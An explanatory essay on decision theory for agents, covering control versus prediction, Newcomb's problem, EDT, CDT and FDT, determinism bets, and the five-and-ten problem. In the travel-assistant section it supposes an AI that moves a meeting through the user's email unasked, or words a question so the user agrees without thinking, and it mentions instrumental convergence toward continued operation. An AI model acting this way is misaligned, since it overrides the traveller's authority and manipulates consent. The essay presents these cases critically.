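# How AI agents should distinguish what they can control from what they merely predict

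## What it means to control something or only to predict it

An agent is anything that chooses among actions based on its beliefs and goals, such as a person, a company or a program that books flights. To choose well, it has to distinguish what its choice can affect from what it can only predict. Decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy and economics, includes this distinction in the setup of every problem. The standard example of what goes wrong when an agent confuses the two involves a student and an exam.

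The student wonders whether to study. Either she will pass, she reasons, or she won't. If she is going to pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she is going to fail, it is wasted effort too. So she had better not study. The online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attaches numbers to the four possible results, according to how much she would like each one:

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
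|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying *dominates* studying, meaning that it has the higher number in every column. Dominance normally settles which act to choose, but it doesn't here because the student's choice changes how likely each column is. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. If we weight each result by its chance, studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying comes to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

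Suppose she had assigned passing a single probability p, whether or not she studied. Studying would then be worth 9p − 8 and not studying 7p − 2. Not studying would be better by 6 − 2p, which is at least 4, so she would choose it however carefully she estimated p. Her mistake would be to treat her chance of passing as fixed when it depends on whether she studies.

*The Lazy Argument* quotes Cicero's version of this ancient mistake: a sick man is destined either to recover or not to recover, whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed that fate settles everything, replied that some events are "co-fated". The call, the doctor's visit and the recovery belong to one causal chain, and the recovery doesn't happen without the call. An outcome can therefore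 be settled in advance and still depend on what the agent does.

### Acts, states and policies

The textbook's opening chapter breaks a decision into acts, states and outcomes. The *acts* are the agent's options. The *outcomes* are the possible results, described fully enough to include everything the agent cares about. The *states* are the outside circumstances that determine which outcome each act would lead to. An outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants it, and an act's *expected utility* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The 0.1 and −0.6 above are expected utilities.

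The states have to form a *partition*, meaning that they don't overlap and leave nothing out. They also have to be independent of the acts, and this is where the student's table fails. "Will pass" is no circumstance that she finds herself in. One can repair the table by asking how passing depends on studying, and using the answers as the states. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, her credences split like this:

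| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The expected utilities are again 0.1 and −0.6, but not studying no longer dominates, because studying is better in the middle column. Nothing she does now changes which column she is in, so she can only estimate it.

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of choice on states of this kind, which he called dependency hypotheses. Another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, made the sorting explicit in the formula itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. Skyrms writes K for a full specification of the factors the agent's act may not influence, and C for a specification of factors it may influence. The expected utility of an act A is then

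EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A).

The inner sum calculates how the act would do against one fixed background, letting the C factors vary with the act. The outer sum averages these results over the backgrounds, using weights P(Kᵢ) that are the same for every act. The student's error is to treat a C factor as part of the fixed background K.

An agent that acts many times needs a *policy*, a rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. *Stoic Ethics for Artificial Agents* (Murray, 2017) uses the example of a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. In this example, an agent with the best possible policy controls its choice of actions but not the dynamics, the rules by which the environment responds.

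### Evidence and influence

"The probability of passing if she studies" can mean how likely she is to pass given that we see her studying, or how likely she would be to pass if we got her to study. Seeing one event can make another more likely by our lights even when the first has no effect on the second. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, another head becomes more likely, since the coin may well favour heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives an example from Richard Jeffrey in which a fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and then brings a storm. Someone who sees the mercury drop should expect a storm, but nobody can cause one by forcing the mercury down.

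An observer who learns a fact *conditions* on it, which means updating beliefs on the fact as evidence, including evidence about its causes. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it do(a), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes it as "breaking" the arrows that lead into the variable on a causal diagram. An intervention changes beliefs about the variable's effects but not about its causes.

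The same entry gives an example in which this difference changes the best choice. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on about one day in five and cannot tell when. The deficiency tends to make her eat a banana and tends to give her a migraine, but bananas do not cause migraines. She values a banana at 1 and a migraine at −20. If she conditions on her act, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 if she eats the banana and 0.12 if she doesn't, so eating has an expected value of roughly −12 and abstaining −2.4. If she treats her act as an intervention, the probability is 0.26 either way, so eating is better, at −4.2 against −5.2 for abstaining. By abstaining, she would give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that a migraine is likely, without making the migraine any less likely.

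*Evidential decision theory* ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had done them, and in its simplest form it implies that Cheryl should abstain. *Causal decision theory* ranks acts by what they bring about, which implies that she should eat. Defenders of the evidential view reply that if Cheryl knows she is choosing freely, she no longer believes that the deficiency is influencing her choice, and conditioning then gives the same result as intervening. The dispute is hardest to settle in Newcomb's problem, where someone has already predicted the choice and acted on the prediction.

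### How much control is control?

Studying raises the student's chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9. It doesn't guarantee a pass, and a long tradition holds that she therefore doesn't control the result. In *The Handbook*, a second-century manual of Stoic advice, Epictetus separates what is within our power (opinion, aim, desire and aversion) from what is beyond it (body, property, reputation and office). This is the Stoic dichotomy of control. The standard is strict, since what is in our power is "unrestricted, unhindered", and almost anything can hinder a person from keeping their property or passing an exam.

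The Stoics used the dichotomy to decide what their happiness should depend on. They held that health lies outside our power and makes no difference to happiness, but that a wise person will normally still eat well and exercise. Using the dichotomy as a planning rule would lead back to the student's mistake.

William Irvine, a modern writer on Stoicism, proposed a third category for things over which we have "some but not complete control". His example, which Abdaal reproduces in *The Trichotomy of Control*, is a tennis match, in which the player should aim to play as well as possible, which is wholly up to the player, rather than to win. Robertson, in *A response to James Warren's review in Polis, 26, 1, 2009*, objects that the third category is an illusion, because something partly under our control just has some parts that we control and others that we don't, and it would be better to spell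 out which. Cicero's archer, for example, controls the aim but not whether the arrow hits.

Both can be right for planning. The student's first table, in which the probability of passing varies by row, fits Irvine's view. The repaired table fits Robertson's, since it separates the act she fully controls from circumstances she can't affect. The two tables give the same expected utilities. But an agent should not treat a small influence as no influence. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a measure that passes only if all 1,000 eligible voters turn out for it, and argued that a voter who cares only about the common good should vote only if reasonably sure that the other 999 will. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* corrects his calculation. If each vote reduces welfare by 1 unit and the measure is worth more than 1,000 units, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone else votes is enough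 to justify voting.

In a stronger sense of the word, control requires more than influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says an agent has control when it can choose goals that are within its reach and would not come about anyway, and can then dependably achieve them. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Buying a lottery ticket raises the odds of winning, but nobody controls the win without a way to cheat. A farmer who grows a good harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, despite having influenced a great deal. On this account, control also depends on who is meant to have it and at what level. For example, a delivery company may control when parcels arrive while leaving the driving to its drivers.

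Power is different again. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent with more power can bring about a wider range of probability distributions. This is a measure of options, and an agent can have many options without having set itself any goal. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) restates an older definition of power over people, from the political scientist Robert Dahl. On this definition, an employer has power over a worker to the extent that the employer can bring about actions the worker would not otherwise take. Any claim that an act influenced something likewise requires some view of what would have happened without the act.

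### Controllable, uncontrollable, off-limits

A planner needs the weak sense of control, in which a factor is *controllable* if its value depends causally on what the agent does, even slightly. A factor is *uncontrollable* if the agent's present act cannot influence it, so the agent can only predict it. Decision theory's tables have no column for a third kind, the *off-limits* factor, which the agent could influence but is meant to treat as given.

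Suppose a software assistant is booking a trip to a business meeting in Lisbon. It chooses the flight and the hotel. It can't control fog at the airport, but it can check the forecast and allow time for delays. It could also use the traveller's email to write to the other participants and move the meeting to the afternoon, when the flights are 200 euros cheaper. But the traveller asked it to book a trip around the meeting, so it should not change the time.

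An assistant can be wrong about what it can influence in two ways. It can treat something controllable as fixed, as when it drops the best flight because it is full, although the airline keeps a waiting list. It can also treat something fixed as controllable. For example, people tend to buy refundable tickets when a trip already looks doubtful, so travellers with those tickets cancel more often. An assistant that sees this pattern in its records might buy a non-refundable ticket to make a trip more likely to go ahead, and give up the refund for nothing. It can correct both errors through experience, by joining the waiting list to see what happens and by varying the type of ticket at random and counting the cancellations.

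The assistant can't learn from such an experiment whether it may move the meeting. It might correctly predict that the other participants would agree and that the traveller would save the 200 euros. It might even predict that the traveller would say yes if asked. That prediction is useful, and human assistants often act on such guesses in small matters, but it is only evidence about permission. The permission itself comes from the traveller, who can grant or withdraw it without changing whether the assistant can move the meeting or what would happen if it did.

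So an assistant that moves the meeting unasked has made neither of the two errors. It was right about what it could influence, and a better model of the world would only have helped it find more meetings to move. It also had an incentive to act, because leaving the meeting alone costs 200 euros on the measure it is trying to improve, whereas it loses nothing by leaving alone fog that it could not shift. This incentive may be quite general if *instrumental convergence* is at least partly right. This is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and continued operation.

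Both boundaries can move. If the assistant had started without access to the traveller's email, it could not have controlled the time of the meeting until it asked for access and got it. If it words a question so that the traveller says yes without thinking, it has moved the boundary of what it may do. A designer can write these boundaries into an agent, the agent can learn them from data, or the people it works for can state them as they go. For any agent that plans, we need to ask who sets the boundaries and whether the agent can move them.

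## Newcomb's problem: is a prediction of your choice within your control?

The travel assistant could run an experiment to find out whether ticket type affects cancellations, but an experiment wouldn't settle Newcomb's problem. People who agree about every cause and effect in the problem still disagree about what the chooser should treat as fixed. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

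A player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. He has made such forecasts about many people and is right 95% of the time, whichever choice they make. The player knows all this and wants only to get as much money as possible.

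| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act. If the player one-boxes, she should be 95% confident that the million is there, and if she two-boxes, only 5% confident. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the resulting expected utilities, counting each dollar as one unit:

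- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

A much less accurate predictor would be enough. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value under EDT whenever he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, since nothing the player does now can change them. Let q be her probability that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which equals 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is better by 1,000 for every value of q, so she doesn't need to estimate q.

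### "Why aren't you rich?"

The best argument for one-boxing is the record of past players. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The player's only aim is money, and the player can choose which group to join. One-boxers therefore question whether two-boxers are reasoning well, since so few of them get rich.

Two-boxers reply that one-boxers leave richer because they had better options. Similarly, people who fly business class are generally richer than people who fly economy, but buying the expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On their view, a one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 wasted $1,000, because taking both boxes would have yielded $1,001,000. A two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have got nothing by taking only one box.

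Nozick's original paper also contains an argument about a well-informed friend. Suppose the player's friend watched the predictor fill the boxes and can signal to her what to do. Whether the opaque box is empty or full, the friend will signal "take both", because that gets the player an extra thousand. The player therefore knows the advice without seeing the signal, and EDT implies that she should ignore it.

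EDT can imply that she should pay to stay ignorant, as Brian Skyrms pointed out. Suppose the predictor threatens to show her the contents unless she pays $100,000. If she refuses and follows EDT, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so refusing has an expected value of about $51,000. Paying and then one-boxing has an expected value of $950,000 − $100,000 = $850,000.

Both sides can agree about what to do before the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a partial reconciliation in which a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box, because this disposition would cause the predictor to fill the box. The player can control the contents only until the forecast is made. A causal theorist can say that a player who takes both boxes after that is choosing well, even though theyprepared badly.

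Some defenders of EDT think that it implies two-boxing after all. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that the player's beliefs and desires cause both her choice and the prediction. If she knows these beliefs and desires, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so the million is equally likely whether she takes one box or both. The argument fails if the predictor knows something she doesn't about how she decides, because her choice is then still evidence about what he predicted.

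### One problem, two partitions

Much of this dispute comes down to how to divide the possibilities into states. The statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice gives an act the value

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ) · U(A & Sᵢ).

Each state Sᵢ has the same weight for every act, so the states have to be independent of the acts. Otherwise we repeat the student's mistake about her exam. A state is causally independent if the act has no influence on it, and evidentially independent if its probability is the same given any of the acts. According to *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, requiring causal independence gives CDT, and requiring evidential independence gives EDT.

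The table above uses the contents of the box as states. They are causally independent of the player's act, but they are not evidentially independent. We can also draw the table like this:

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The forecast has a 95% chance of being right whichever act she chooses, so the states "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong" are evidentially independent of her act. If we put these states into Savage's formula, one-boxing is worth 950,000 and two-boxing 51,000, and neither act dominates. If we instead use the contents of the opaque box as states, two-boxing is worth 1,000 more.

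Each side can accuse the other of the student's mistake. A causal theorist will object that "forecast right" is not a fixed circumstance, because it depends on what the player does. If the predictor expected one-boxing, the forecast is right if the player takes one box and wrong if he takes both. An evidential theorist will object that there is no single q, because the chance of finding a million is 0.95 if the player takes one box and 0.05 if he takes both.

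Richard Jeffrey's theory, the classic form of EDT, avoids the choice of partition by letting the weights vary with the act:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A & Sᵢ).

Both tables give 950,000 and 51,000, and so would any other partition of the same possibilities. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require a list of what the agent can influence, which its defenders count as an advantage because causation is hard to define. The drawback is that the theory cannot distinguish making the million more likely from finding out that it is likely.

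Skyrms's formula, with its uncontrollable factors K and controllable factors C, does represent this difference:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | Kᵢ & A) · U(Cⱼ & Kᵢ & A).

In Newcomb's problem, K₁ is "the million is in the opaque box", with probability q, and K₂ is "the opaque box is empty", with probability 1 − q. These probabilities are the same whichever act the player is considering. C₁ is "the player gets the $1,000" and C₂ is "she doesn't". Under either K, two-boxing makes C₁ certain and one-boxing makes C₂ certain. The inner sums for K₁ and K₂ are therefore 1,001,000 and 1,000 for two-boxing, and 1,000,000 and 0 for one-boxing. Weighted by q and 1 − q, the two-boxing sums total 1,000 more than the one-boxing sums.

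Suppose we now move the contents of the opaque box from K to C. Nothing that matters is left in K, so the outer sum has a single term with a weight of 1. The inner sum becomes Σⱼ P(Cⱼ | A) · U(Cⱼ & A), which is Jeffrey's formula, and the values return to 950,000 and 51,000. The two calculations use the same beliefs, wants and arithmetic, and differ only in whether we list the contents of the box as something the player controls.

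David Lewis's formula is shorter:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · U(Kᵢ & A).

Lewis's Kᵢ are dependency hypotheses, which specify as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. Skyrms's K instead lists facts outside her influence, which for the student include how hard the exam is and how much she already knows. For her, a dependency hypothesis would be "she passes only if she studies", which was a column in her repaired table. In Newcomb's problem, Lewis's version of "the million is there" is "one box would yield 1,000,000 and both would yield 1,001,000". Where chance plays a part, a dependency hypothesis gives the chance each outcome would have under each act.

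The two versions usually agree. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that they give every act the same value if three conditions hold: in each version, a K and an act together fix the chances of the outcomes, the agent's credences follow those chances, and one version's way of dividing up the K's refines the other's. Skyrms avoided Lewis's approach because he found sentences about what would happen ambiguous. A one-boxer might say, "If I were to take both, the box would be empty, because the predictor would have seen it coming." Lewis has to exclude this reading of "would", whereas Skyrms stipulates that whatever the act doesn't influence stays fixed.

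### Controlling the output of a procedure

Under both EDT and CDT, an agent evaluates a single act of her own. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) argues that she should instead treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function, the procedure that produces her act, and ask which output would have the best results wherever something computes or models that function.

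Yudkowsky and Soares compare the player and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, although neither affects the other. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on what it returns. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence* and treat causal dependence as a special case of it. An accurate predictor has a model of the player's decision procedure. When the player imagines her procedure returning "both boxes", she should imagine his model returning it too and the opaque box being empty, so she takes one box.

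Functional decision theory (FDT) therefore agrees with EDT about taking one box, but it agrees with CDT that Cheryl should eat the banana. Her potassium deficiency made her likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines, but unlike the predictor, it doesn't model her reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by arguing that even a CDT agent would draw it when making promises in advance. The agent would bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast, because the promise would cause him to fill the box. She would refuse to bind herself to avoiding an act that is merely a symptom of a disease, because the promise wouldn't make her healthier.

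Defenders of CDT often say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. A predictor could also give a million to everyone who picks options in alphabetical order, but the prize wouldn't make that a good way to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays them only for what it predicts they will choose. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however they decide.

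This reply is good, but FDT has a strange consequence. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if he expects the player to leave the thousand when she sees that both are full. She looks and sees the million. CDT and EDT both imply that she should take both boxes. FDT implies that she should leave the thousand, and so treat a fact she can already see as dependent on her decision. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people who would take the thousand almost never find the million.

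They also compare the case to one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will rescue him only if she can tell that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay even after he is safe. But their intuition may come from gratitude or the duty to keep a promise, and neither applies in Newcomb's problem.

To evaluate an option that her procedure doesn't select, an agent using FDT also has to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't. This is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT, but they point out that mathematicians reason well enough about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false.

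It is also unclear which systems count as modelling the agent. A predictor who simulates her thinking step by step surely does. One who guesses from her age and education may be right just as often, but his evidence looks more like a symptom of a disease. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's success rate but not his method.

### Choosing an act and choosing a decision theory

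The predictor's method is central to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026), which models Newcomb's problem as a set of equations, each giving the causes of one variable. The act and the agent's decision theory are separate variables. The act can't affect the forecast, since the forecast comes first, but the decision theory may, because a predictor might pick up its effects in a person's body language or brain activity.

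Sjölander then imagines a policy-maker who could instil one decision theory in a whole population, for instance through education. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. If everyone follows CDT, everyone two-boxes, and the average payoff is x + z(1 − p), where p is the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing. If everyone follows EDT, everyone one-boxes, and the average payoff is z(1 − p′), where p′ is the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing in that case. The CDT payoff minus the EDT payoff is x − z(p − p′), so CDT does better only if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than x/z, which is one in a thousand for the usual prizes.

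We can't infer from the 95% success rate whether this condition holds. A predictor who relies on age and education could be right 95% of the time in today's population and still not notice that a school had taught its pupils to one-box. His forecasts would stay the same, so each pupil would lose $1,000 by following the lesson. If he reads their decision procedure instead, the same lesson could gain each pupil nearly $1 million.

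This helps assess the "why aren't you rich?" objection to two-boxing. The wealth of one-boxers is a good reason to instil one-boxing if the predictor responds to how people decide, but not if he relies on other traits that happen to accompany one-boxing. Sjölander's result assumes that people understand the situation correctly and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour one box. It ranks decision theories by what would happen if a population adopted them. A two-boxer already facing the boxes can accept all of this and reply that she is choosing an act rather than a decision theory, and that her act does not affect the prediction.

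### When the past fixes the act

CDT requires an agent to identify what its act cannot influence. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets in which holding the past and the laws of nature fixed leads to problems, even though these seem to be the safest things to treat as beyond the act's influence. Kment describes one of these bets in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*.

A player is certain of determinism, the view that the laws and the state of the world at any one time settle everything that ever happens. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state and the actual laws guarantee that she will not raise her arm now. Raising her arm and keeping it down are both bets on P:

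| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | +10 | −1 |
| Keep arm down | +1 | −10 |

She has no influence over P. If p is the probability of P, the expected value under standard CDT is 11p − 1 for raising her arm and 11p − 10 for not raising it, so she should raise it. But two of the four cells are impossible, because P is false if she raises her arm, and she loses 1, while P is true if she keeps it down, and she wins 1. Following CDT therefore means choosing a certain loss over a certain gain. This is harder to defend than two-boxing, because a two-boxer could get $1,001,000 with luck, whereas nobody can raise an arm and win 10.

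*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga, 2021) shows that the trouble affects more than one version of CDT. Elga considers two bets for a player who thinks that some deterministic theory D is more likely true than false. In the first, she raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D, and she wants only to be right, so she should surely endorse it. In the second, H is the proposition that D and the state of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small extra prize for keeping her hand down. H is about the world in 1900, so the reasoning behind two-boxing applies and she should keep her hand down.

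Elga proves that no theory can give both answers if it values each option by what to expect supposing that she takes it, and does this supposing in the same way for both bets. Supposing that she raises her hand, let a be the probability that D and H are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D is false. Supposing that she keeps it down, let d be the probability that H is true and D is false, and f the probability that both are false. D and H can't both be true if she keeps her hand down.

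Endorsing D in the first bet requires a > d + f. Keeping her hand down in the second, however small the extra prize, requires a + b ≤ d, and therefore a ≤ d. These requirements can't both hold. Elga also shows that no way of supposing an act can leave the probabilities of both H and D unchanged if D is more likely than not. This is a problem for CDT because its list of uncontrollable factors ought to include both H and D.

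Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that the two bets need not involve the same probabilities by the time the player acts. Fusco treats a deterministic theory as a very good predictor. In Fusco's example, a woman in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. She starts out 75% confident that he expected her to stay, so staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As she settles on staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

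In a separate problem, a predictor has paid her $20 if he expected her to stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus regardless. Going is better by $5 whatever he expected, and as she goes she becomes surer that he expected her to go. She began both problems with the same credences and ended with different ones. Elga's proof rules out reaching both of his answers with a single set of final credences, but not with the same initial credences. If she faces both problems at once, their payoffs are added together and going no longer dominates staying, so CDT has no fixed verdict for her to violate.

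This is a fair answer to Elga's proof, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's bet on P, where raising the arm is ahead by 9 at every value of p. James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, argues instead that if the past settles the player's act, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should consider only the possibility that it doesn't.

Kment objects with a different bet. Suppose an agent is almost sure that determinism is true. Betting on it wins $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the case she is almost sure of and bet against determinism to win $1.

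Kment's own proposal combines the two theories. An agent should hold fixed every fact that her decision doesn't affect, and should assess each option on the assumption that those facts leave it possible. If they settle what she does, assuming that an option is possible amounts to assuming that she takes it, and this is conditioning, as in EDT. If they leave both options open, the assumption adds nothing and CDT applies. The value of an act is then

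U(A) = w · EDT value of A if predetermined + (1 − w) · CDT value of A if not,

where w is her probability that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A, given that they leave A possible. In Ahmed's bet w is 1, so she keeps her arm down and wins 1. In Newcomb's problem she should one-box if she is certain that the past settles her choice and two-box if she is certain that it doesn't.

Critics of such views find the change between these verdicts too abrupt. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the player thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past gives one of her options a 99.99% chance without guaranteeing it, one-boxing is worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. If she is certain that the past guarantees one of her options, one-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000. Kment replies that an option's value depends on how likely the million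 is given that the option is possible, and that this probability really does change that much.

The change is more gradual for someone who is unsure about determinism, because w can take any value in between. If w is the same for both options, a value of about one in a thousand is enough to make one-boxing better with these figures. On Kment's account, then, a player who gives determinism even a small chance should usually one-box.

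## Agents that predict their own choices

Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the player will choose, and she can try to forecast it too. She knows her own habits, so she might be 70% confident that she will take both boxes. Some philosophers hold that she can't have such a probability while she is still deciding. Isaac Levi summarized this thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The thesis covers only her own predictions about the choice she is making now, so she can still predict what she will choose next week, and onlookers can predict what she is about to do.

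If the thesis is right, a planner should count its present act among the things it controls and never among the things it forecasts.

### Betting on your own act

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they accept. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth one euro if it rains is 70% confident of rain. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that this method fails when people bet on their own actions.

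Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, set out a version of the argument with two gambles. For example, suppose a woman can accept a gamble on a fair coin that wins 10 on heads and loses 6 on tails, for an average gain of 2. She can also take a side bet that pays her 5 if she turns the gamble down and costs her 5 if she accepts it.

| | Takes the side bet | Refuses the side bet |
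|---|---|---|
| Accepts the gamble | −3 | 2 |
| Turns the gamble down | 5 | 0 |

A bystander who was 70% confident that the woman would accept the gamble would expect to lose 2 on the side bet (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5) and would refuse it. But she should take the side bet and turn down the gamble, however confident she was beforehand that she would accept it. For her, the side bet adds 5 to the payoff for declining the gamble and subtracts 5 from the payoff for accepting it. The table doesn't include her credence about her own act, so her choice can't reveal it.

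The agent's credence about her own choice also seems to make no difference to EDT's recommendation. EDT weights outcomes by P(S | A), which is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so the probability of the act divides out. As long as the predictor is 95% reliable, one-boxing has an expected value of 950,000 whether the player thinks she is 10% or 90% likely to do it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that bets can't measure these credences but denies that this rules them out. He concludes only that probabilities and betting rates are less tightly connected than they might seem. Similarly, water has a temperature even if a thermometer can't measure it because the thermometer is hot enough to warm the water.

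James Joyce uses such credences in his model of deliberation. The agent starts with partly formed intentions, which Joyce counts as a special kind of belief about what she will do, and revises them step by step as she compares her options. These credences can matter under CDT. In Fusco's example, where a predictor has left either $10 in Hoboken or $15 in Secaucus, staying in Hoboken is better only if the woman is more than 60% confident that he expected her to stay. Her credence that she will stay is useful evidence about what he expected, so it affects that confidence. But Joyce agrees with Levi that it is a fallacy to argue directly from "I will probably do this" to "I should do this". He also holds that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

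Some philosophers hold that agents can't have credences about their own choices while deliberating. Alan Hájek thinks this thesis would seriously damage probability theory, and Liu and Price discuss several of his objections in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). On the usual Bayesian view, credences change only in response to new evidence, but on this thesis a credence vanishes when deliberation starts and reappears when it ends. The agent would lose other credences too. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will worry. It also seems odd that onlookers could have a probability for his choice when he can't, since he usually has better evidence than they do.

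Liu and Price reply that ordinary thinking leaves gaps like these all the time. Suppose a detective was 75% confident this morning that the butler did it and is now working through new evidence. She has no settled credence about his guilt or anything that depends on it. She has this gap because she has more evidence than her colleagues, who are not yet reconsidering anything.

They attribute what is right in the thesis to a feature of first-person thought that philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not about your mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are about to do, you normally think about what would be best to do. Suppose the owner of a guest house asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order toast. The second question just repeats the first. Your phone could answer the second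 question with a forecast, but it doesn't make the decision.

Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce calls partial intentions beliefs and Levi doesn't, but both deny that an agent should choose an act because she thinks she will probably do it. Liu and Price seem right, and the wording matters even less for a machine, since a program can store a probability for its next action whatever we call it. The important question for a machine is whether knowing its own action can interfere with its choice.

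### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how an agent that cares only about money and reasons correctly about itself can end up taking a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten.

Their agent is a program that knows its own source code and the source code of its world. The world pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof that "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof, because the 10 is worth more.

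Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true.
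3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this from the source code.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can prove P.

So there is a proof of P, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent takes the 5 because it has proved that the 10 would be worth nothing, and it could prove this only because it takes the 5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the long search led to the mistake.

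We could change the agent to look for the shortest proof about what each bill is worth and then take the better bill. In this simple world it would take the 10. But if we replace the world with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious.

An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will take the 5, it assigns probability zero to taking the 10, and calculating the expected value of taking the 10 then involves dividing zero by zero. So the probability an agent assigns to its own act may have no effect on most calculations, but it can't be zero.

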